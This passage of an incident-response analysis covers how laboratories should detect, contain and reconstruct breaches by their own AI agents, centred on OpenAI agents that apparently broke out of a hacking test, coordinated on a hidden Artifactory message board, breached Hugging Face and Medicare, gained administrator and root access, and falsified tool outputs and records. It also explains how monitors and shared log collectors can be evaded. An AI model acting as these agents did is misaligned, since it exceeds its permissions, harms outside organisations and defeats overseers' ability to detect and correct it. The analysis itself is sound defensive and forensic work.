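By the dates in OpenAI's table, those 30 days would still cover 26 June, when agents became administrators, but not the first file in April, the first note on 12 May or the first use of Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May. Investigators who read all the surviving logs would find a consistent record and conclude that the trouble started in late June, two months after it actually did, even though nobody had tampered with the logs.

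If a compromise began on day C, the laboratory keeps logs for R days and it orders deletion to stop on day P, then the stretch without logs lasts P − R − C days, if that number is positive. C and R are already fixed when an investigation begins, so investigators can shorten the gap only by making P earlier. If the responders to the port-sweep alert on 27 June had ordered a halt to deletion, a 30-day log would have reached back to 28 May, and the investigation would have had 22 more days of records than with an order on 19 July. Such an order requires only extra storage and does not interrupt research, so staff can give it even if they let a run continue.

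The suspect period can extend back past the oldest surviving log entry, because a log that starts on 19 June cannot show whether anything happened on 18 June. For the period without logs, investigators depend on evidence that carries its own dates, such as stored files, code history and other companies' records. OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory when it took the server offline on 5 July, which may be how it could date a file to April.

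A laboratory also has to retain every kind of record an investigation needs for long enough. If it keeps transcripts for a year but network logs for two weeks, it could read an agent's months-old claim to have reached an outside server but could not check it. Records of sign-ins, administrative requests and network connections take up little space compared with transcripts, so a laboratory short of storage should probably keep them longest.

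### Breaches that came to light through old records

How long a laboratory should keep its logs depends on how late it might discover a problem, and two other cases from 2026 suggest that 90 days is too short.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June local time, or 18:00 to 19:00 UTC the day before. Neither OpenAI nor Medicare is known to have received an alert. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed old training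 and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the access by 12 August, up to 55 days after the break-in.

The Australian government waited longer to learn of the break-in. OpenAI sent its notice on 10 September to an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team found it about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, 84 days after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

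OpenAI's understanding of the case seems to have changed after it gave notice. In its email of 10 September, it said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, according to A News, it was saying that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI might have used "credentials" differently in the two statements, but the simpler explanation is that it found more when it looked again. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company "should have handled our response better". A developer may detect an incident without recognising its full extent, so a victim who relies on the first notice may search too narrowly.

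In an even older case, Claude models broke into three organisations during hacking tests that Irregular, an outside testing company, ran for their developer, Anthropic. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* dates the earliest incidents to April and reports that neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then, the earliest breach was 84 to 113 days old. Anthropic announced its findings on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs.

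One of these incidents did trigger security systems elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes how a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, during which 15 real systems ran it. But Anthropic still had to discover from its own records that its model had made the package.

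| Case | Earliest known date | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access at OpenAI | 26 June | An overloaded server | Almost 9 days |
| Signing key stolen at OpenAI | 13 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls | Just over 6 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI's review of old runs | Up to 55 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April | Anthropic's review of old runs | At least 84 days |

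The two long delays ended because someone decided to check the companies' own records, which had held the evidence all along. Anthropic has acknowledged that it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts. Reading a sample of finished runs every week would have helped, and better sensors might have too. The figures cover only breaches that somebody eventually found. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had other, undiscovered breaches, which would make the typical delay longer.

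### Comparison with human intruders

Security companies track a similar measure, dwell time, for human intruders. It is the number of days an intruder spends in a victim's systems before anyone detects them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, gives a worldwide median of 14 days for the cases it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The report's executive edition (Mandiant, 2026) attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden longer, often in network-edge devices that lack the usual monitoring.

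Comparison with these figures makes OpenAI's six and nine days look better than they should. Dwell time is counted from an intruder's arrival, but OpenAI's agents had authorised access, so they have no equivalent starting point. The delay before the 19 July alert is 90 days if counted from the first file on 20 April. If the port-sweep alert counts as detection, the June figure falls to about one day. Mandiant's median also covers many victims, whereas the OpenAI figures come from one company in one summer.

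Given how fast the July agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters, a response that would be quick against a person could still come after a large group of agents had done its damage. Detection latency for agents should therefore be judged against how fast they advance, and six days is very long by that standard.

Before the July attack, METR ran a pilot study of agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of that study, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning agents running outside their developer's control, but could not make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. This is somewhat reassuring about containment but much less so about latency, because people won't actively try to shut down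 a deployment they haven't recognised.

### Would chain-of-thought monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI now uses automated systems to read its agents' reasoning and actions during research runs and look for signs such as cheating or attempts to get around security. It claims the deployed version would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

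The claim is believable for this one case. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had focused on internal coding work, so many research runs had little or none. The agents also produced a lot of text that a monitor could have read. Wijk and colleagues found that within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. That was on 8 July, about two and a half days before an agent first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems, at 04:38 on 11 July.

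But a day's warning would not necessarily have prevented all the harm to outsiders. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents ran code inside an application that a customer was hosting with Modal, a cloud computing company. The page would have had to arrive 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach to precede that. OpenAI's wording is consistent with a page that early, but OpenAI does not claim it would have come then.

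The claim is much weaker as evidence about the next incident. OpenAI ran the test itself, on a case whose outcome it already knew. It also says it improved its reviews' ability to find this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". If the same lessons shaped the monitor, the July runs were a poor test of it. The agents were also unusually easy to catch because they openly described their attempts at deception in their chain of thought, and a model that wrote less about its plans would be a harder test.

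OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate with the claim, so nobody can judge whether staff would have taken the alert seriously. Its retrospective review covered billions of runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms per billion runs, and people who receive that many soon learn to dismiss them.

A page also has to lead to a decision. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert and broadly the right explanation for it, but the run continued. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a concern, and it expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had met these deadlines after the security alert of 19 July and the pause had worked, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, before they read the 956 secrets or did anything else in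 the list above. That is a stronger argument for the new arrangements than the retrospective test.

A fairer test of the monitor would use cases that did not inform its design. OpenAI could run it unchanged on transcripts from Anthropic's three breaches, if Anthropic agreed, or on runs in which a separate team had planted misbehaviour. OpenAI could then publish both the catches and the false alarms. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim because verifying OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation.

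## Stopping the agents without destroying the evidence

The quickest way to stop an agent is to switch off its machine. That also erases the machine's memory, temporary files and open connections, which may hold the only record of what the agent was doing. But an agent can use any time responders spend collecting evidence. According to OpenAI, agents had a working attack on the rebuilt Artifactory at 03:06 on 13 July and held it back until other agents gave a signal. They used it to steal the server's signing key 5 hours and 40 minutes later. Someone watching the server during those hours might have thought the danger was passing.

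### What disappears first

The usual advice on what to save first comes from *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, a short Internet Engineering Task Force guide known as RFC 3227. Brezinski and Killalea (2002) advise responders to collect evidence in its "order of volatility", starting with whatever will vanish soonest. For a typical computer, they start with the processor's registers and cache, then take the memory and the lists of running programs and network routes. Temporary files come next, followed by the disk, logs held on other machines, the physical layout of the network and archived media. They advise against shutting down a machine before collection is complete, partly because an intruder may have changed the shutdown routine to destroy evidence.

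An agent run leaves evidence in more places than one computer. The table below adapts the order to such a run.

| Evidence | What destroys it | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Live context, the text the model is working from | Ending the run or resetting the container | Withhold the agent's next turn and save the text |
| Container state, including running programs, memory and open connections | Stopping or restarting the container | Suspend the container and copy its memory |
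| The virtual machine's disk | Reinstalling the machine | Copy the whole disk, bit by bit |
| Central logs | Scheduled deletion, or an agent with administrator rights | Suspend deletion and copy the logs elsewhere |
| Backups | Newer backups that overwrite them | Take them out of rotation |

The live context can differ from the transcript. When a run grows too long for the model to hold, the software typically replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The context then shows what the agent could still read when it stopped. OpenAI lists abuse of compaction among the ways its models tried to tamper with their records.

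The order of collection should also depend on what the agents can delete. Logs normally last much longer than memory, but an agent with administrator rights over a log server can destroy months of them in seconds. Responders who suspect an agent has these rights should copy the logs first, or at the same time as the memory.

### What container resets erased

The most volatile evidence is easily lost, as the July transcripts show. Containers sometimes reset during the runs, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased both the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of that period. Messages the agent had posted on Artifactory remained there.

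Wijk and colleagues measured the damage by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the commands that wrote them. They found the commands for 93. Two of the others came from a period that a reset had erased. The same agent had written both, and it later remarked in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending. Another three were written between half an hour and about three and a half hours after the transcripts of the agents that wrote them broke off. The investigators could not fully trace the last two.

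They estimate by a separate method that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. The resets came in waves, the two largest late on 10 July and early on 11 July, around the time agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face. If many agents lose the same hours, investigators have fewer other transcripts to fill the gaps.

Resetting a container can destroy evidence, so a laboratory that resets its containers automatically should stop doing so when an investigation begins, or save each container's state before it resets. A responder who restarts a suspicious container may do the same damage.

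### A containment sequence

A laboratory could take the following steps, several of them at the same time if it has enough staff.

1. **Move the responders to channels and machines that the agents cannot read.** During the Hugging Face break-in, agents obtained working tokens for that company's internal messaging platform. OpenAI does not report that they read the responders' messages, but an intruder with such access might learn which accounts the responders planned to close next.
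2. **Record every action, with its time and the name of the person who took it.** Otherwise investigators may later mistake a responder's change for an agent's. Brezinski and Killalea also want a note of how far each machine's clock differs from universal time.
3. **Suspend the scheduled deletion of logs and backups.** Staff can do this before they decide whether to stop the runs.
4. **Cut outbound network access.** This protects other organisations and keeps the agents from sending data out. Responders should make the cut at a gateway or firewall that the agents do not control.
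5. **Pause the agents and take snapshots.** The model usually runs on different machines from the container, so the laboratory can withhold the agent's next turn while leaving the container intact. It must then suspend the container too, because scripts that the agent started will keep running.
6. **End the runs.** Responders should stop every run that could have reached the same shared services, since the remaining agents could continue the work.
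7. **Copy the evidence to storage under separate control.** The accounts that administer the research systems should have no rights there. Responders should compute a hash of each copy and analyse a second copy, so that the first stays unchanged.

The fourth step is risky because, as Brezinski and Killalea warn, disconnecting a machine may trigger "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when they detect that they are offline. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe such a program in July, but the agents built some of the parts. They left scripts that sent a message when the scorer read a particular file, and one agent's monitor posted regular signals so that others would notice when its container reset. Responders should therefore suspend the containers within seconds of cutting the network, which in practice requires a script prepared in advance.

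A partial cut also alerts the agents to a change. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, some noticed that their credentials had stopped working. In the examples Wijk and colleagues quote, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, another considered making a new token, and a third informed the board. None of the three concluded that responders had found them. A more suspicious agent might have hidden its work or worked faster.

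Memory snapshots of 10,000 containers using 8 gigabytes each would take up 80 terabytes. A laboratory without that much storage could pause every container but take snapshots only of those that had contacted the suspect service. For the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, the snapshots would take up just under 10 terabytes.

Responders also have to examine a suspect machine without trusting it. Brezinski and Killalea advise them to bring their own programs on read-only media, but caution that even these may give an incomplete picture if the intruder has altered the operating system's kernel. On 19 July agents got root access through a kernel flaw. A snapshot taken from outside the virtual machine is safer if the agents have not also taken over the host.

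Ending a run does not remove what the agent has left elsewhere. On Hugging Face's machines, agents installed a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents at OpenAI would have left that script running, so responders also need to warn the other organisation.

Evidence can be dangerous if it stays where agents can read it. After the theft of 13 July, the stolen signing-key material and code for forging tokens remained in parts of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without signing in. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found this material and used it to become administrators again.

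### What OpenAI did in July

On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI was right to keep the storage, which staff under pressure to restore a service can easily wipe. The previous day's outage had probably already erased the server's memory.

The replacement server started with an empty cache, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch had erased every message left on the old board. The preserved storage should still contain those messages, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript and no board activity from before the switch. The empty cache also gained OpenAI little time. The first runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents had posted a message on the new server by 16:01 the next day.

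The second response began on 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders terminated six pods (the units in which a cluster runs its containers), disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. One of these accounts lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. Any agent or person with the password can keep using such an account.

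Disabling a repository can leave its contents in place, but terminating a pod destroys its memory. OpenAI does not say whether it copied the six pods' memory before terminating them, or whether it saved the disks of the machines it knew to be compromised before reinstalling them. It may have done both and left this out of its account, which was written for the public, but how much anyone can still learn about 19 July depends on whether the memory and disks were saved.

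OpenAI dealt more clearly with the files that agents had stored outside the company. The agents had kept stolen credentials and attack tools in somebody's account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Some of the files were public and could have helped other attackers, so OpenAI preserved the files and arranged their removal. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. This helped show that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them, it might have taken longer to find the connection.

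OpenAI then widened the containment. It initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the affected research environment, where it also blocked and later removed Artifactory. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and it moved the saved copies of that model family to restricted storage. This preserved the model as evidence but prevented Wijk and colleagues from running it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either, so nobody could test whether it would behave the same way under other conditions.

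### Stopping at once or watching longer

Responders have good reason to watch a human intruder before cutting off access. An intruder who loses one stolen account will know that responders are looking, and may return through another account they have not found. If the responders wait, the intruder may reveal the other accounts.

The argument for watching is weaker when the agents are the laboratory's own. The laboratory can pause all of them at once and read their transcripts afterwards, and a paused agent cannot react to being discovered. Watching also gives agents time to recruit one another, which they did quickly on the July message board.

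The better argument for watching agents is that responders may not yet know which runs to stop. If they stop too few, the remaining agents may continue the attack, as events in July suggest. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped together. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them. All eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. The sudden end also left the investigators unable to say whether the coordinators would have managed to cheat on their tasks.

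Uncertainty about which runs are involved is usually a reason to pause more of them, because the laboratory can resume any that turn out to be uninvolved, perhaps after losing some hours of work, but cannot undo a break-in at another company.

It is reasonable for responders to watch the agents before stopping them if they have verified that the agents cannot reach anything outside a closed test, new evidence is being copied off the system as it appears, and someone with the authority to stop the runs is monitoring them. Watching can also be right when the suspect is an outsider with stolen credentials, but the laboratory should still pause its own agents in the affected systems, which would make the outsider's activity easier to see. If agents have administrator rights, unapproved internet access or another organisation's data, responders should stop them at once and accept the loss of some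 evidence.

By this standard, OpenAI should have stopped the run on 27 June, when its responders already knew that the test was no longer closed.

### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

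The rule requires staff to justify letting a run continue after an alarm. In June the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, they would have needed proof that the alarm was false. But half an hour is still a long time for agents. On 19 July they went from root access on a machine to creating a container with wide privileges in 36 minutes. Responders should therefore cut outbound access and suspend log deletion while they are still deciding whether to stop the run.

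Whether the port-sweep alert in June should have paused the run depends on what counts as a false positive. On a strict reading, the alert was true and should have paused it. But staff could also call such an alert false because they expect a hacking test to set it off. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs. If the list applies even when staff can explain the behaviour, it would close this loophole.

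OpenAI is also working on a system to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not answer quickly. That would protect outsiders at night or during a wider emergency, but it could destroy the live context and the containers' memory before responders had seen them. A better system would cut network access, suspend the containers and save their state, and terminate them only if suspension failed. Staff might also be more willing to pause a run over a doubtful alert if they knew they could resume it.

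## Reconstructing events from independent sources

Once responders have stopped the agents and copied the records, investigators have to work out what happened from records that often disagree. Agreement between two records is strong evidence only if the agent could not have altered both. Investigators should therefore find out how each record reached them before comparing the contents.

### Three logs through one collector

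Suppose a laboratory keeps an access log from its package server, a host log from the machine that runs it and a firewall log, and a single collector program receives all three and writes them to storage. An agent that controls the collector can omit the same hour from each log, so the three logs amount to one source. If all three are empty for the hour after 3 a.m., that is barely stronger evidence that nothing happened than one empty log would be.

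Investigators can test whether records are independent by tracing each one from the event to the copy they hold and listing every machine and account that could have changed it. They then compare the lists with the access the agent may have had. If a single stolen password or compromised machine would have been enough to change two records, they count as one source.

Whether the Artifactory log and its host machine's log count as independent sources depends on the date. From 08:46 on 13 July, agents could run code in OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory, but they had no confirmed way to alter the host machine's log. At 15:59 on 19 July they got root access on the host, which gave them access to both logs. Entries from before then still count as two sources if copies were already stored somewhere the agents could not reach.

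This test covers only tampering. Two records that no agent could reach can still share an error, for instance if both machines took the time from the same faulty clock.

### Sources an agent could hardly reach

The table ranks likely sources from hardest to easiest for an agent inside the laboratory to alter. The ranking is an inference, and a single password stored where an agent can reach it could change the order. A network flow record gives a connection's two addresses, its time and the amount of data transferred, but not the contents.

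| Source | What an agent would need to alter it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | Control of the backup before it went offline | Files and accounts on a known date | Nothing about events between backups |
| Outside companies' logs | A separate break-in at each company | Requests that left the laboratory | The company may have deleted them or refuse to share them |
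| Billing and power data | Access to the provider's accounts or the building's meters | Machines that ran or existed without a log entry | Too coarse for a single command |
| Network flow records | Control of the gateway or of the store behind it | Which machines exchanged data, and when | A relay hides the true sender |
| Cloud providers' audit logs | Administrator rights, to switch off logging or delete exported copies | Administrative requests | A thief's requests look legitimate |

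Some logs kept outside the laboratory were exposed to tampering in July. According to OpenAI, agents got root access on at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, so a log kept only on that machine would not count as an independent source.

Billing data could have helped reconstruct the events of 19 July. That day, agents created load balancers (devices that spread incoming traffic across servers) and storage volumes in OpenAI's cloud environment, and somebody deleted the volumes at 17:11. A provider that charges for storage by time would normally still list a deleted volume on the bill. Power data is useful only for detecting much larger activity, such as a hidden training run on hundreds of processors, because one agent among tens of thousands would not visibly change a meter reading.

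Staff memories don't fit the ranking, because no agent can edit them. But people remember what their screens displayed, and if a dashboard drew on a false log, their memories will contain the same error. Staff are most useful on questions that no log covers. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them. It is best to interview people early and separately, before they have read one another's accounts.

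### Putting everything on one clock

A combined timeline needs a row for each event, with the original timestamp, its source, the corrected time and a margin of error. Investigators should keep the original timestamp because they may later revise the correction.

If a clock is wrong by a constant amount, one event that appears in two records is enough to correct it. Clocks also drift, so two such events are better. Suppose a server's clock was 40 seconds fast at 09:00 and 64 seconds fast at 21:00. It gained 2 seconds an hour, so at 15:00 it was about 52 seconds fast, and an entry stamped 15:00:52 belongs at 15:00:00.

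The July transcripts were harder to reconstruct because they didn't record when each action happened. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by running the `date` command or receiving a dated reply from a web server. They then spaced the actions evenly between those moments. If an agent saw 10:00 at action 40 and 10:30 at action 100, they would place action 60 at 10:10. This method assumes that every action took equally long, so one slow command can make the estimated times of nearby actions wrong.

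When the investigators tested their estimates against known times, 90% fell within about a minute and 99.8% within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covered stretches where the times were easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. The agent had seen the time for ten of them, and those times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten were estimates, and they were right to within a few minutes. This second check is small but more convincing, because it used times from outside the transcripts.

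The known times are not fully reliable either, because an agent that could falsify a command's output could also have falsified a date. Wijk and colleagues discarded any time that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its recorded start and end. This check would catch a crude forgery but not a shift of a few minutes.

### Entries that ought to exist

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many log entries are missing from how often a program should have produced them. The script that agents left on Hugging Face's machines fetched new commands every five seconds, or 720 times an hour from each machine. If the log of the server holding the commands showed only 360 requests from one machine in some hour, either the script ran for half the hour or half the entries are missing. One long gap between entries would suggest that the script stopped, while many short gaps would suggest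 that the log lost entries.

When agents unexpectedly stop posting, investigators can also check another record for signs of what happened. On 9 July an agent called ARVO66040 told others on the message board to stop an experiment in which agents tampered with their own tool outputs, because the volunteers had all stopped posting. Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. The next-highest count for any five minutes in the surrounding 16 hours was four. The researchers did not confirm that the experiment had ended those runs, but the transcripts support the agent's suspicion.

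Messages can also appear to be missing when nobody deleted them. The investigators' software listed about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages from the transcripts, while the board held a little over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues attribute some of the excess to double counting and probably more of it to messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. The server's replies would show whether a particular post succeeded, since a server normally returns different status codes for successful and failed requests.

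A missing record is stronger evidence that an event didn't happen when the source is normally more complete. Suppose an agent writes that it reached an outside server, investigators think the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the firewall log shows no such connection. If the firewall normally records 99% of connections, the chance that the agent reached the server falls from 50% to about 1%. If it records only 60%, the chance falls to about 29%. Investigators therefore need to estimate how complete each source is, which they can often do by comparing it with another source.

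### Estimating what neither source recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Investigators can treat two logs as the two catches. Suppose source A has 400 events, source B has 500, and 250 appear in both. B therefore recorded 250 of A's 400 events, or 62.5%. If B also recorded 62.5% of all events, the total is 500 divided by 0.625:

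N ≈ (400 × 500) / 250 = 800

Together the logs contain 400 + 500 − 250 = 650 different events, so about 150 are missing from both.

The estimate assumes that an event's presence in A makes it neither more nor less likely to be in B. It also assumes that investigators can recognise the same event in both logs. The table shows how the result changes when an assumption fails.

| What happened | In A | In B | In both | Estimate | True total |
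|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each log lost events by chance | 400 | 500 | 250 | 800 | 800 |
| An agent also deleted 80 events from A, 50 of them in B | 320 | 500 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Clock errors hid 50 of the matches | 400 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| One agent removed 200 further events from both logs | 400 | 500 | 250 | 800 | 1,000 |

Deleting entries from one log does little harm. The estimate stays at 800, and the number of events that appear only in B rises from 250 to 300, which gives investigators more gaps in A to examine. Clock errors make the estimate too high, so investigators need to correct the clocks before calculating it.

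The method fails if an agent deletes the same events from both logs. The 200 removed events do not count toward any of the three numbers, so investigators would calculate that 150 events were missing when the true figure was 350. An agent can do this if it controls a shared collector or has administrator rights over two separate log stores.

A third source that the agent could not alter would expose the deletion, and even a small one can help. Suppose log C recorded a random 200 of the 1,000 real events. If the estimate of 800 were right, about 162 of C's events should appear in A or B, because those logs contain 650 of the 800. Investigators would instead find about 130, or 65%. Dividing 650 by 0.65 gives the true total of 1,000.

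### Tracing messages to transcripts

Wijk and colleagues made this kind of comparison in one direction, tracing sampled messages from the board to their roughly 1,300 transcripts. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, and the samples came only from the roughly 63,000 entries that were separate messages.

The investigators initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. The selected transcripts evidently held a minority of the relevant activity, perhaps 30%. OpenAI then searched for any agent whose transcript contained the board's address and supplied 1,196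 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators discovered the falsified tool outputs only after they received this larger set. Selecting transcripts by known signs of an attack is likely to miss activity that nobody knew to look for.

In the final trace, they found the commands for 93 messages and identified the agent responsible for six of the other seven. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of it. The figures differ because many transcripts had lost part of an agent's work.

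At the usual 95% confidence level, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and 99 out of 100 with anything above about 94.5%. "Well over 95%" is therefore a slightly stronger claim than the sample supports, though it may well be correct. A sample of 1,000 would have given a more precise estimate.

The trace starts from messages that survived on the board, so it cannot include deleted ones. To look for deletions, investigators would have to start from successful posts in the transcripts and search for them on the board. Suppose they found 98% of those posts, and the transcripts held 93% of the board's messages. With 63,000 messages on the board, the estimated total would be about 64,300, of which about 90 would be missing from both sources. That estimate would not count messages an agent had removed from both.

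Neither source records activity that did not involve the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the search for the board's address excluded every agent that had not used the board. An agent that acted alone to break into another system would appear in neither source, no matter how many messages the investigators traced.

Agents also left messages in other parts of Artifactory, for example by requesting discussion pages with invented names, which the server then stored. They shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets as well. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. This estimate excludes channels outside Artifactory, and Wijk and colleagues found it plausible but did not check it carefully.

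Investigators could look for solitary agents by sampling from network flow records instead of the board. They would list the containers that contacted an unexpected address and check whether they have a transcript for each. Relayed traffic would complicate this, but a container's connection to the relay would still appear in those records if the gateway recorded internal traffic.

### What Hugging Face recovered

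Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the target's side and published a post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dated 27 July. The company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The earliest took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the post-mortem's passage on method in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

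Hugging Face started its reconstruction from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox, which the agents had used as a base. It matched the actions in those logs to shell commands and then to its own platform logs, including logs from the machines that process datasets. The agents had encrypted most of their payloads and split them into pieces, and Hugging Face used an AI model to decipher most of these.

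A companion replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the total as 17,613 actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of those actions fell on 11 July, about twice as many as on any other day. Message traffic on OpenAI's board also peaked that day. The two counts come from different companies' systems, so their agreement is good evidence that the attack peaked on 11 July.

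The sandbox logs may be unreliable, because OpenAI reports that the agents had root access inside the outside application they used as a base and could probably have edited records there. Investigators can check events from 11 July onward against Hugging Face's own logs, since the agents entered its production systems that day. But by noze's figures, 4,914 of the recovered actions, or 28%, date from the two days before. For those, OpenAI's transcripts are probably the best available check.

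The total is also a minimum. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 events as the "full attacker action log", but the later post-mortem refers more cautiously to actions that the company was able to recover. The July disclosure also mentions separating real damage from decoy activity, so the number of recorded actions does not directly measure the harm.

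Published accounts need the same test of independence as logs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and OpenAI's own report drew partly on work by Wijk and colleagues, who had used OpenAI's data. These accounts may agree because they share sources. The 16 July disclosure is less detailed but more independent, because Hugging Face wrote it before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Companies about to exchange evidence should first write down their findings and deposit a hash of the document with an outsider, so that they can later show which findings came before the exchange.

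A third party also made a partial record. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat intelligence service automatically catalogued two public Hugging Face repositories where agents were storing files. The service listed 544 files, retrieved 510 of them, and recorded its own timestamps for the uploads. The timestamps run from 17:01:52 on 11 July to 01:38:36 on 12 July, less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The agents could have put false material in the files, but they had no known way to change the service's timestamps.

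### Comparing the timelines

| Event | One record | Another record | Separate origins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents begin creating messages from directory names, 8 July | 16:01 (OpenAI) | About 23:00 (Wijk and colleagues) | No |
| Agents run code on an outside sandbox, 9 July | 04:01 (Hugging Face) | 08:30 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | 09:41, with 14 credentials (OpenAI) | About 09:40, with two credentials (Wijk and colleagues) | No |
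| Many agents stop, 12 July | About 01:30 (Wijk and colleagues) | Last captured upload at 01:38 (SC Media) | Yes |

The seven-hour difference on 8 July probably arose because the sources labelled the same events differently. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent behind the board began creating test directories about seven hours before it posted its first message, which puts the tests at around 16:00. OpenAI may have counted one of these tests as the first message.

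The conflict on 9 July is more serious. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports, from Hugging Face's timeline, that agents ran the first recovered root-level command on an outside sandbox at 04:01. OpenAI reports that agents first ran code in the Modal-hosted application at 08:30 and first got confirmed root access there at 11:34. Ordinary clock drift would not produce a gap of hours. The two companies might mean different sandboxes, or OpenAI might have required stronger proof before calling root access confirmed. OpenAI might also lack the transcript of the agent that got there first.

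Another entry in OpenAI's table supports the earlier time. At 03:32 an agent posted on the board an access key and complete instructions for attacking the Modal application. Hugging Face's time of 04:01 is 29 minutes later, a plausible interval for agents working at this speed. If both companies mean the same sandbox, agents broke into it about four and a half hours earlier than OpenAI's table suggests. Investigators should search for transcripts of agents that read the posted instructions before 08:30.

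The two accounts give times for 10 July that agree to within a minute, but this is weak corroboration because both draw on OpenAI's records. The agent may have reported two working credentials first and the rest later. If somebody kept a copy of the public dataset where the agent found them, it would settle how many there were.

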